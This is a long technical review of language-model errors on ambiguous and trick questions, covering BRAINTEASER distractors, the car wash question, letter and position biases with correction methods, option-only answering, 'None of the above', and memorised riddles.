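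Gu and colleagues found a similar gap in models that reason before answering. On underspecified questions, the models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of the time. Further training on questions with missing information raised the rate for a Qwen3 model from 21.1% to 63.6%. But the model identified the missing information in its written reasoning in 77.8% of cases, so it still sometimes answered despite having identified the problem. When they trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, the models almost always declined once they had detected the problem.

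A multiple-choice test can allow for this by including an option that says the question is ambiguous. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025) similarly used a list of possible referents for plural pronouns, in which some entries signalled ambiguity. But GPT-4o's results with pronouns suggest that a model may overuse such an option once the prompt draws attention to it. The test would also need unambiguous questions with the same option, so that a model that always chose it would lower its score.

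## Choosing the answer that sounds plausible

A model can choose an option that is wrong under every reading of the question, perhaps just because the option is associated with some of the question's words or has common phrasing. In the cowboy puzzle, for example, the holidays and the two days in bed both sound like reasons for a delay.

### Writing distractors from a list of premises

To write distractors for the sentence puzzles, Jiang and colleagues first listed what each puzzle states and what a reader would assume. They picked out the premise that the solution overturns and left it alone. For ideas on how to change the other premises, they used COMET, a model that generates likely causes, consequences and obstacles for an event. They kept the ideas that fitted the story, and annotators edited them. For the cowboy puzzle, the result was:

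| Premise | Where it comes from | Option that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| The cowboy rides in on Friday | The text | None |
| He stays for two days | The text | Distractor: he spends the two days in bed |
| He rides out on Wednesday | The text | None |
| Wednesday is a day of the week | Common sense | Right answer: his horse's name is Wednesday |
| Sunday is two days after Friday | Common sense | Distractor: Friday and Saturday are holidays |

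Careful editing keeps the distractors wrong. Jiang and colleagues say this method guarantees that they are wrong because the misleading premise is still in place, but that doesn't quite follow, since dropping any one of the five premises would remove the contradiction. If the cowboy had stayed for five days, for instance, he could have left on an ordinary Wednesday. The bed option is wrong because it only adds a detail about the two days, and the holidays option is wrong because a holiday doesn't change the order of the days.

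The distractors for word puzzles come instead from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, or from the same Wikipedia category as the answer. For example, one puzzle asks which cheese is made backwards. The answer is Edam, because it is "made" spelled backwards, and the distractors include mozzarella and cheddar. A solver who misses the spelling trick has little reason to prefer one cheese to another, so a wrong answer to a word puzzle is weaker evidence of what attracted the model than a wrong answer to a sentence puzzle.

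### Associations that contradict the question

In another BRAINTEASER puzzle, the solver must pick the animal that has no wings but will fly. The answer is a caterpillar, which gets its wings later. ChatGPT and the largest FlanT5 model chose an eagle. Jiang and colleagues think the models associated "wings" and "fly" with birds and picked a bird, although an eagle has wings. An eagle fits only if you ignore the word "no". It is wrong even if you read the question literally, so it isn't a literal distractor.

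An association can also lead models to reject the right answer. In one puzzle, a driver with a broken headlight sees a black dog on an unlit road. The solution is that it was daytime, but the mention of darkness suggests night, and the models chose "The driver is good at listening". The same association should help with a puzzle in which Jenny reads at night in a house with no light, because darkness suggests a book in Braille. Jiang and colleagues write that it did help, yet their list of errors gives "It was daytime" as the models' choice for this puzzle. They don't count how many errors come from associations, so these examples don't show how common the error is.

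People make similar mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one scenario, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but both people and models often chose "warmer". When the soup was on the stove, both did well. People also did well when told that the soup got colder and asked where it had been, so they had the knowledge but didn't always use it.

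People were right 71% of the time overall. The best open model did about as well, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and some defended them, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the human errors. People therefore make errors of association too, and strong models can make fewer of them.

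### Why a score below chance is informative

A model that learned nothing useful about four-option questions should get about a quarter of them right. To do much worse, it has to favor options with some feature that is more common in wrong options than in right ones. Jiang and colleagues found such a case in CAR, a model with extra training in common sense, which scored 10.9% on sentence puzzles.

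CAR answered 68 of 627 items correctly, while guessing would get about 157. The gap is far too large to be bad luck, even if CAR tends to get all three versions of a puzzle right or all three wrong. Its answers are even useful for elimination, since ruling out its choice each time and guessing among the other three options would be right about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among all four.

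Some models score below chance because they fail to give a usable answer, as Mistral probably did with one of Take and Tran's prompts. That can't explain CAR's result, because the researchers scored the options it was given and did not rely on text it wrote. They evaluated several versions of RoBERTa in the same way, without training any of them on BRAINTEASER:

| Model | Further training | Sentence puzzles (%) | Word puzzles (%) |
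|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | None | 43.4 | 20.7 |
| RoBERTa-large (CSKG) | Questions made from databases of everyday knowledge | 39.1 | 22.0 |
| CAR | Similar questions, with a different way of choosing wrong options | 10.9 | 29.9 |
| RoBERTa-large (RiddleSense) | Riddles | 47.5 | 27.0 |
| Random guessing | | 24.4 | 25.3 |

The scoring method can't be the only cause, since plain RoBERTa scored 43.4% with it. Extra knowledge doesn't seem to be enough either, because the CSKG version lost only about four points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that learning commonsense associations generally harms this kind of reasoning, but most of their evidence for a large effect comes from CAR.

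CAR's training may have made it especially likely to choose the distractors. Many of them began as suggestions from COMET, another model of everyday knowledge, so they may resemble what CAR learned to accept as right answers. Or CAR may have mostly chosen "None of the above". Always choosing that option would score about 6%, close to CAR's result. CAR did much better on word puzzles, so this preference would have to depend on the kind of puzzle. That could happen if the scoring method favoured short options, because the other options average about nine tokens in sentence puzzles and three in word puzzles. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often CAR chose each wrong option, which would help to separate these explanations.

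### Competition between wordings

Methods that score the text of each option can also favour a wrong answer because a model splits its probability for an idea among the many ways to word it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.04 to each of "His horse is named Wednesday", "His horse is called Wednesday" and "Wednesday is his horse", and 0.06 to "Friday and Saturday are holidays". The horse explanation totals 0.12, twice as much as the holiday explanation. But only one wording of the horse explanation is among the options, so it scores 0.04 and the holiday explanation scores higher, at 0.06.

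Holtzman and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it surface form competition. They proposed dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt, so that an option doesn't score higher just because it is a common phrase. The problem arises mainly when options are scored by the probability of their text. A model that has all the options in its prompt and answers with a letter doesn't have to divide its probability among different wordings.

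*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, provides a clear example of wording affecting scores. It tests whether models can answer like writers from 1831 to 1930. Its 866 questions have right answers from texts of the period and three to seven distractors each. For open models, the researchers compared the average probabilities per token of the right answers with those of the distractors.

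By this measure, a Qwen 2.5 model with 72 billion parameters scored 10.8% on filling gaps in historical passages and 8.8% on writing a passage to fit a given context. Guessing would score between 12.5% and 25% on questions with one right answer. The same model scored 38.0% on questions of knowledge and inference. Underwood and colleagues explain that answers in the first two groups are long enough for style to determine their probability, and that the model can assign a higher probability to modern wording than to the original. For example, an 1888 medical textbook calls "the ventricular stroke" the "real cause" of blood flow, while a modern model writes "primary driver".

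Further training on old texts supports this explanation. It raised a smaller Qwen model's score on the gaps from 8.6% to 36.2%, but its score on knowledge and inference fell from 37.0% to 34.4%. The model seems to have learned which wording to expect rather than more facts.

Underwood and colleagues also examined which distractors won on the 346 questions that needed the finest judgement. The first column of numbers below covers cases where a model gave the distractor a higher probability than the right answer. The second covers cases where another language model, acting as judge, preferred the distractor to the answer the model had written itself.

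| Kind of distractor | Beat the right answer on probability (%) | Beat the model's own answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Partly valid answer | 64 | 69 |
| Other answer written by a language model | 55 | 35 |
| Written by a person | 39 | 24 |
| From another real source | 37 | 20 |
| From the same book | 28 | 24 |
| Said by the same character | 23 | 33 |
| Negation of the right answer | 17 | 44 |

Partly valid answers beat the right answer most often, as expected if the people who marked them in advance judged them well, so choosing one isn't a complete failure. Among the other alternatives, those written by language models most often had a higher probability than the right answer, well ahead of those written by people. A negation of the right answer presumably keeps most of its words, so it should have won about half the time if only wording mattered. It won 17% of the time, so the models were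 also sensitive to content, unless the negated sentences simply read awkwardly.

A model can also write a plausible but poor answer and still choose a better one when offered both. When Underwood and colleagues had reasoning models choose between authentic answers and low-scoring answers the models had written, the models chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. Results from open-ended questions therefore don't transfer directly to multiple choice.

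### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, this question spread on social media: You want to wash your car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should you walk or drive? The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. As in the puzzle about the barber, the difficulty is in what the question leaves unstated, since none of its words is ambiguous.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich gave general models the car wash question with a forced choice between "walk" and "drive". On the first try, 42 of the 53 answered "walk". Over ten more tries, five models always answered "drive", 33 never did, and the other 15 varied. Wunderlich published the test on the blog of Opper, a company that provides access to models. In a later, undated poll on Opper's site, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models answered "walk".

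Some people get the question wrong too. Of 10,000 people who saw the same two choices, 71.5% correctly chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better over their ten tries. GPT-5 got seven out of ten right, about the same as the human average.

The models' explanations suggest that some of them considered the need for the car but didn't base their answers on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the first try, but for an irrelevant reason. It wrote that walking burns food energy, and that producing the food causes more pollution than a short drive. In the next ten tries, it gave the same reason but chose walking each time.

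Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how distance competes with the need for the car. They took seven open models and varied the distance d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance they calculated

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

so that a positive score favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, the car wash scores followed the coffee shop scores down as the distance grew, at a lower level:

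s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

The shift δ averaged between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. In six models it was too small to outweigh a short distance, and they switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving throughout, mainly because it had little preference for walking even before the shift. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only 0.9, so a shift of −2.5 was enough to make it negative.

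These scores measure the model's preference before it writes any reasoning. In Wunderlich's test, which required a reason as well as a choice, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" in only one of ten tries. A model's answer to this one question can therefore depend on how you ask it, and a right answer is weak evidence that the model treats the car as necessary.

### BrainBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 similar questions in 20 categories, five in each. In one, your boat needs repairs and you must choose whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. In another, your internet connection is down and you must choose whether to search online for help or phone the provider. Tang tested eight general instruction-tuned Claude and GPT models. The models answered in their own words, and another language model judged the answers.

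Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, scored highest, at 80.3%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini both scored 39.7%. Models averaged 40% on the hardest categories, which were questions where an object has to be present, as in the car wash question, and questions about what you can see from a particular position.

Open answers have no fixed chance level, although Tang calls 40% "near chance". In the published examples about an object that must be present, the question offers two choices, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini scored 0% in that category. As with CAR, a score so far below chance suggests that something led the models to the wrong answer, and the obvious explanation here is the short distance.

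Extended thinking raised overall accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, but its effect varied by category:

| Category | GPT-5.4 (points) | Claude Opus 4.6 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests and sarcasm | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| Answer already stated in the question | +20.0 | +20.0 |
| Object that has to be present | +13.3 | −6.7 |
| Scope of a word, such as "exactly" | +13.3 | −20.0 |
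| Negations and exceptions | −13.3 | 0.0 |
| Everyday physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |

Tang interprets the drops as overthinking, in which a model's first answer is right but further reasoning leads it to a wrong one. The data are too limited to support this. The paper says that each model answered every question ten times, which would make 1,000 answers per model, but it reports only 300. The category scores also differ by multiples of one fifteenth, which fits five questions with three answers each. If so, one question going from always right to always wrong would lower a category's score by 20 points. None of the large drops appears in both models, whereas the gains on indirect requests and on answers stated in the question do, so there is better evidence that thinking helps in those categories.

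BrainBench also has no human baseline. Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people, but more than a quarter of the people in Wunderlich's test chose to walk. All eight models failed the same three questions every time, and without human answers we can't tell whether the models share a weakness or the answer key is questionable.

### When the obvious answer is right

Like BRAINTEASER, BrainBench has only questions with a trap. To find out whether models also recognise when the obvious answer is right, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit was meant to reverse the right answer. In one pair, the edit is that you go to the car wash only to buy a gift card, so you don't need the car and should walk. Another edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which is easy to carry. Each question offered two labelled options, and five people judged each version to check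 that the right answer had changed.

Let p_A be how often a model chooses the more demanding action, such as driving, when a hidden requirement makes it necessary. Let p_R be how often it chooses that action when the requirement is gone. The difference measures how well the model's choices follow the requirement:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always answers "drive" gets every question in the first group right, but its S is zero. The table shows four of the ten models tested.

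| Who answered | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models were more likely to apply a requirement that wasn't there than to miss one that was. Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question with a requirement correctly but ranked fourth by S. People did better than nine of the ten models, but their scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same judgements to select the questions.

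Models still did worst on questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be present. They chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement, and GPT-5.4 was correct only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on the car, models chose driving 46% of the time on average. Short distances therefore still cause errors in models that handle most hidden requirements well.

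### Can a better prompt prevent the error?

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried to correct the car wash answer by changing the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always failed when given only the question. When Jo had it work through the situation, task, action and result, it was right in 85% of 20 tries. Details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%. Jo thinks stating the task first makes the need for the car explicit.

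The improvement does not always hold in longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) used the same four steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 tries. When the same instructions were put inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 tries with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

Neither study included a version in which walking was the right answer, so the four steps may simply have made "drive" more likely. Li and colleagues used their paired questions to test three other prompts on four models. Only one of the twelve prompt-model combinations reliably improved S, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering left its accuracy almost unchanged on questions where a requirement applied. On questions where none applied, the model chose the more demanding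 action about five percentage points more often.

### Results from newer models

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models on 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests include numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, refusing the impossible plan and explaining why in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight of the models scored below 30%.

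These scores exaggerate how often the error occurs in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had failed and rewrote those that were too easy for it. The models also answered without multiple-choice options, and an option naming the problem might have helped them.

Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the request without mentioning the problem in 31.1% of cases, and mentioned the problem but went along anyway in another 13.5%. For GLM-5.1, mentioning the problem but going along anyway was the most common outcome, at 44.0%. Models that had gone along with a request could often supply the relevant facts when Wu and colleagues asked about them without the misleading task. Many of these errors therefore come from failing to apply a fact that the model can state, much as people failed to apply what they knew about soup and stoves.

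## Answering from the options and their order

A model can choose an option because it has a particular letter, comes early in the list or sounds like a right answer. These errors don't depend on how the model interpreted the question, but they still matter when the question is ambiguous, because a slight preference for a letter can decide between two readings that seem about equally good.

### Preferences for a letter or a position

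Zheng, Zhou and colleagues showed how strong these preferences were in the models of the time in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). They moved every right answer in MMLU, a large set of exam questions, to A, then B, then C, then D. A model without a preference would score about the same in all four positions. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of their 20 models.

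| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |

Llama scored 14 points below GPT-3.5 with the options in their original order, but above it when every correct answer was placed at A. Models are biased towards different letters, and *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found some that avoid D.

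Option A normally comes first, so Zheng and colleagues tested the effects of letter and position separately. They measured how much GPT-3.5's accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 points normally and 5.1 when they shuffled the labels so that B could appear in any position. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the labels and had the model give the text of its choice. GPT-3.5's bias was therefore mainly toward certain letters rather than positions. Some other models, including Llama 30B, still clearly preferred certain positions without the labels.

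Encoders that score each option separately can't have either preference, because their input contains no option letters and no list of options. Among the models trained on puzzles, the problem mainly affects generative ones such as Mistral.

### Estimating a preference

One remedy is to ask each question with the options in several orders and average the probabilities for each option's text. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put each option at each letter once. This still requires running the model four times per question.

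Zheng and colleagues reduced the cost by estimating the preference on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and correcting the other answers with it. They assume that a model's probability for a letter d combines a fixed preference for that letter with a belief about the text beside it:

P_observed(d) ∝ P_prior(d) × P_belief(text at d)

Over the rotations, each text appears equally often at each letter. Averaging the logarithms therefore cancels the beliefs and leaves the preference. For m orders,

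P_prior(d) = softmax over d of [(1/m) × sum over orders of log P_observed(d)]

Dividing by this preference then recovers the belief:

P_belief(text at d) ∝ P_observed(d) / P_prior(d)

Suppose the cowboy puzzle had only two options. With the holidays at A and the horse at B, a model gives A a probability of 0.57 and B 0.43, so it answers wrongly. With the options swapped, it gives A 0.75 and B 0.25, so it answers correctly. The formula gives a preference of 0.67 for the letter A and 0.33 for the letter B. Dividing each probability in the first pair by the preference for its letter, and rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives 0.40 for the holidays and 0.60 for the horse. The model therefore favoured the horse, which is the right answer, but answered wrongly in the first order because its preference for the letter A was stronger.

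The correction works only to the extent that the preference stays the same from question to question. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, compared several methods, including this one, on three small models. This correction raised accuracy the most, but it nearly tripled the variation in each option's probability when the options were reordered.

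### Why ambiguity should make this worse

In the example, the model favours A over B by a factor of 2 and the horse over the holidays by a factor of 1.5, so the letter can outweigh the content. If it had favoured the horse by a factor of 4, it would have chosen the horse in both orders. An ambiguous question can produce a near-tie when a literal distractor fits one reading about as well as the right option fits the other. The same letter preference should then change more answers than on clear questions.

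The evidence for this is indirect. Zheng and colleagues found that when removing a model's letter preference changed its answer, the model had usually given the original answer with low confidence, and the new answer had typically been among its top two. Guda and colleagues report that option order matters more on harder questions. In their clearest comparison, between two sets of four-option questions, the probabilities varied two to three times as much on medical exam questions as on ARC, a set of school science questions that were easier for all three models.

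But a model can also be uncertain because it lacks knowledge, and none of these studies varied how ambiguous the questions were. The paired passages in *It Depends* would allow a direct test because they differ in whether common sense settles what a pronoun refers to. If the explanation is right, reordering the options should change more answers when common sense doesn't settle it.

### Newer models and reasoning

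Li, Li and colleagues repeated the answer-moving test on eight recent models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was with the correct answer at its best letter than at its worst.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
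| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. The direct answers support this only weakly, since the gap for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model is almost twice that for the 8-billion-parameter one. Reasoning had a more consistent effect than size, narrowing the gap in six of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2's built-in thinking mode also reduced its bias.

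Strong models have this problem too. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese versions of the questions. Examples can add their own bias, perhaps because their correct answers are unevenly spread over the letters.

### What fine-tuning does to these preferences

Before fine-tuning, a model may hardly respond to the options. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave three pretrained models questions about values and took the most probable option number as each model's answer. The models picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. The paper doesn't treat these choices as opinions, because the models had not yet learned the answer format. Some of the bias that fine-tuning removes may therefore be a failure to do the task.

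Instruction tuning doesn't reliably remove a letter preference. In the Falcon results above, the pretrained model did best when the right answers were at C, and the instruction-tuned version did best when they were at D. The gap between the best and worst letters also grew from about 20 points to 31.

Task fine-tuning looks more promising. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on up to 225 bar-exam questions from each of seven areas of law. Before training, Llama 2 chose C too often and Llama 3 favoured C and D. These preferences shrank with more training questions, and Llama 2's choices were nearly balanced after 75 to 125 questions per area. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 18.5% to 36.8%, but part of the gain came from fewer unusable answers.

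Fernandes and colleagues compared how often the models chose each letter with how often that letter was correct, and did not reorder the options. A model that chose letters at random would look unbiased by this measure. Their results show that training corrected the overall mix of letters, but not whether individual answers still depended on the order of the options.

Guda and colleagues trained models directly for consistency, without an answer key. Their loss penalises a model when the log-probability of an option changes with the order. A model could avoid this penalty by giving every option the same probability, so the loss also penalises spreading probability evenly. On average, the variation across orders fell by 59%, and reversing the options changed about half as many answers. But another measure of bias got worse, because the mix of letters the models chose moved further from the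 mix in the answer key. Phi-2 also improved much less than average. Reversing the options changed its answer on 63% of ARC questions before training and on 62% afterwards.

Another approach uses a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculated that average over five orders of the same options instead of one. Each answer gets 1 for being right or −1 for being wrong, plus another 1 if it matches the most common choice across the five orders or −1 if it doesn't. A right answer that differs from the most common choice therefore scores the same as a wrong answer that matches it.

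They then tested the models on all 24 orders. The table shows how often, in percent, an instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters gave its most frequent answer. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and TinyMMLU is a small selection from MMLU.

| Model and way of answering | GPQA | ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, direct | 40.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 |
| After training, direct | 54.1 | 89.9 | 77.9 |
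| Before training, with reasoning | 53.9 | 84.2 | 74.3 |
| After training, with reasoning | 57.2 | 92.9 | 81.9 |

Training made the model more consistent even when it answered directly, without reasoning at test time. On GPQA, however, reasoning alone helped as much as training alone. Much of the gain seems to come from rewarding right answers, since ordinary GRPO, which doesn't treat option order specially, reached 55.6%, 92.1% and 77.9%.

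A supervised method tested for comparison raised the Llama model's consistency to 49.7% on GPQA but hardly changed it on ARC or TinyMMLU. The same method raised a Qwen3 model's consistency on GPQA from 48.2% to 68.7%, so its effect depends heavily on the model.

Preference tuning could also introduce a bias. It often relies on a reward model, which scores another model's answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models and warns that training could pass it on.

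### Answering without the question

Researchers test how much the options alone reveal by removing the question and asking the model to answer anyway. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran this test on four open models and three benchmarks, giving each model between 5 and 25 examples of the task. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did better than always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 70B did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues. People wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answer.

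The researchers tested whether the models had memorised the answers by showing each question with four identical or blank options. No model did much better than the baseline. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the correct letters, but a model that had memorised the text of an answer could still recognise it among real options.

Some of the success came from inferring the missing question. Llama 2 had to guess the missing ARC question and then answer it. In 43 cases, it chose correctly and its guessed question was answerable. In 42% of these cases, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

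Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran the test on 12 newer models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of ARC questions right without seeing them. They also analysed 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models. One model took a clear shortcut, picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, rejected false statements or guessed what the question was. Their guesses matched the original question in 83% of successful cases and 9% of unsuccessful ones. The written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its answer, but it suggests a mixture of shortcuts and legitimate inference.

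Even legitimate inference from the options is a problem when the question is ambiguous, because a model that never saw the question can't have resolved its ambiguity. Neither study included BRAINTEASER, whose right answers may be easy to recognise. "His horse is named Wednesday" and "The pilot's airplane is named Tuesday" have the same form, and both sound like answers to riddles. A model trained on the cowboy puzzle could choose the airplane without using the question about the pilot. Unlike context reconstructions, testing a puzzle-trained model on the options alone would expose this shortcut.

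### "None of the above"

General models usually choose "None of the above" too rarely. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions in which this option replaced either the right answer or a distractor. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% when "None of the above" replaced a distractor, and 35.0% when it replaced the right answer. Replacing a distractor shouldn't make a question harder for a model that ignores the new option, so the models probably also chose "None of the above" wrongly at times.

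The large drop may exaggerate the problem. If you remove "a fetus" from a question about stages of development, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable answer. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to exclude such questions, but its judgements matched people's on only 72.4% of a sample. People also find questions harder when "None of the above" is correct. In an earlier study that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on those questions.

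How often models choose the option also depends on the alternatives. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three recent models, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on lists where that option was the only right choice. The models chose it 93% to 100% of the time when the other options were random. When the other options were the question's own distractors, the models chose it 79% to 88% of the time on one dataset and 7% to 37% on another.

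Tam and colleagues then fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B model on questions with and without "None of the above", using answers the model had generated itself. They trained a comparison model only on questions without that option. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test questions | Comparison model | Supervised tuning | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original options | 63.2 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
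| "None of the above" is correct | 28.5 | 49.5 | 57.7 |
| "None of the above" is wrong | 64.1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |

Both kinds of tuning raised accuracy when the option was correct and lowered it when the option was wrong. The models chose the option more often but didn't get much better at recognizing when it was correct. Preference tuning had the same two effects on GPQA, which wasn't part of the training.

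Training on BRAINTEASER should push models the other way. "None of the above" was correct in about half of Tam and colleagues' training questions that included it, compared with about 6% in BRAINTEASER. A model trained on these puzzles can therefore lower its loss by avoiding the option. On the test, this habit can lead the model to the right answer when it rates that answer and "None of the above" almost equally. However, the trained Mistral model still chose "None of the above" for the egg puzzle.

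## Repeating a remembered answer and finding tricks that are not there

A model can choose the intended reading of a riddle without working it out if the riddle and its answer were in its training text. A right answer is then weak evidence of how the model handles ambiguity. If someone changes the riddle so that the remembered answer no longer fits, a model that repeats it will be wrong.

### The frozen river

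In one BRAINTEASER puzzle, a man calls his dog from across a river. The dog reaches him without getting wet or using any tools, and the answer is that the river was frozen. Jiang and colleagues report that ChatGPT and the largest FlanT5 model chose this answer for both the original and its rewording. In the context reconstruction, a man has to cross a river but can't swim or use a bridge. The answer is the same, but the models chose the option that he jumped half a mile across the river.

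Jiang and colleagues attribute this failure to memorisation. If they are right, the memory must have depended on other details, such as the dog, because a learned connection between rivers and ice alone would have given the models the right answer in the new version too. The new version may also simply be harder. The original says that the dog stays dry, which hints at ice, and the new version has no such clue.

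The scores for the whole benchmark don't suggest that memorisation was the main problem. A model that relied on remembered answers should do best on the original puzzles, but ChatGPT got 60.8% of the original sentence puzzles right and 67.9% of the context reconstructions. Most of the other models also did best on the context reconstructions.

ChatGPT scored 56.1% on the original word puzzles and 51.8% on the context versions, which fits memorisation better. Jiang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised some of the puzzles. They mention that it began its answer to a puzzle about spelling "cow" in thirteen letters by calling the question a brain teaser. That is not evidence of memory, because their prompt had already told ChatGPT that the question was a brain teaser.

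### Riddles with the trick removed

A reconstruction keeps the trick, so only a trick-free riddle can show whether a model expects tricks everywhere. *The Riddle Riddle* pairs 30 riddles from the internet with trick-free versions that differ by only a few words. Here are four of the pairs, slightly shortened:

| Riddle | Answer | Trick-free version | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cowboy rode into town on Sunday, stayed one night and rode out on Sunday. How? | His horse is named Sunday | He rode out on Monday. How? | Monday is the day after Sunday |
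| Which is largest: circle, square or triangle? | Triangle, which has the most letters | A tiny triangle, a medium circle or a large rectangle? | The large rectangle |
| What do you call a fly without wings? | A walk | What do you call a fly with wings? | A fly |
| A horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away. How? | Nobody tied the other end of the rope to anything | A horse tied to a post by a 5-metre rope reaches food 3 metres away. How? | The rope is long enough |

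The researchers asked nine general models each question ten times, in separate requests, and told them to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each answer was right and whether it relied on a trick or took the question at face value. Its judgements mostly agreed with those of a person who checked 240 answers. The researchers also tested 100 people, who each answered three riddles and three trick-free versions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

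| Who answered | Riddles | Trick-free versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| All models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

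Every model did worse without the trick, while people did much better. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on riddles and the lowest on trick-free versions. But in Li and colleagues' study of paired questions like the car wash one, the same model avoided the more demanding action 82% of the time when nothing required it, so it doesn't have a general inability to notice when an obvious answer is right. The two labelled options in those questions may have helped, though the questions also weren't versions of famous riddles.

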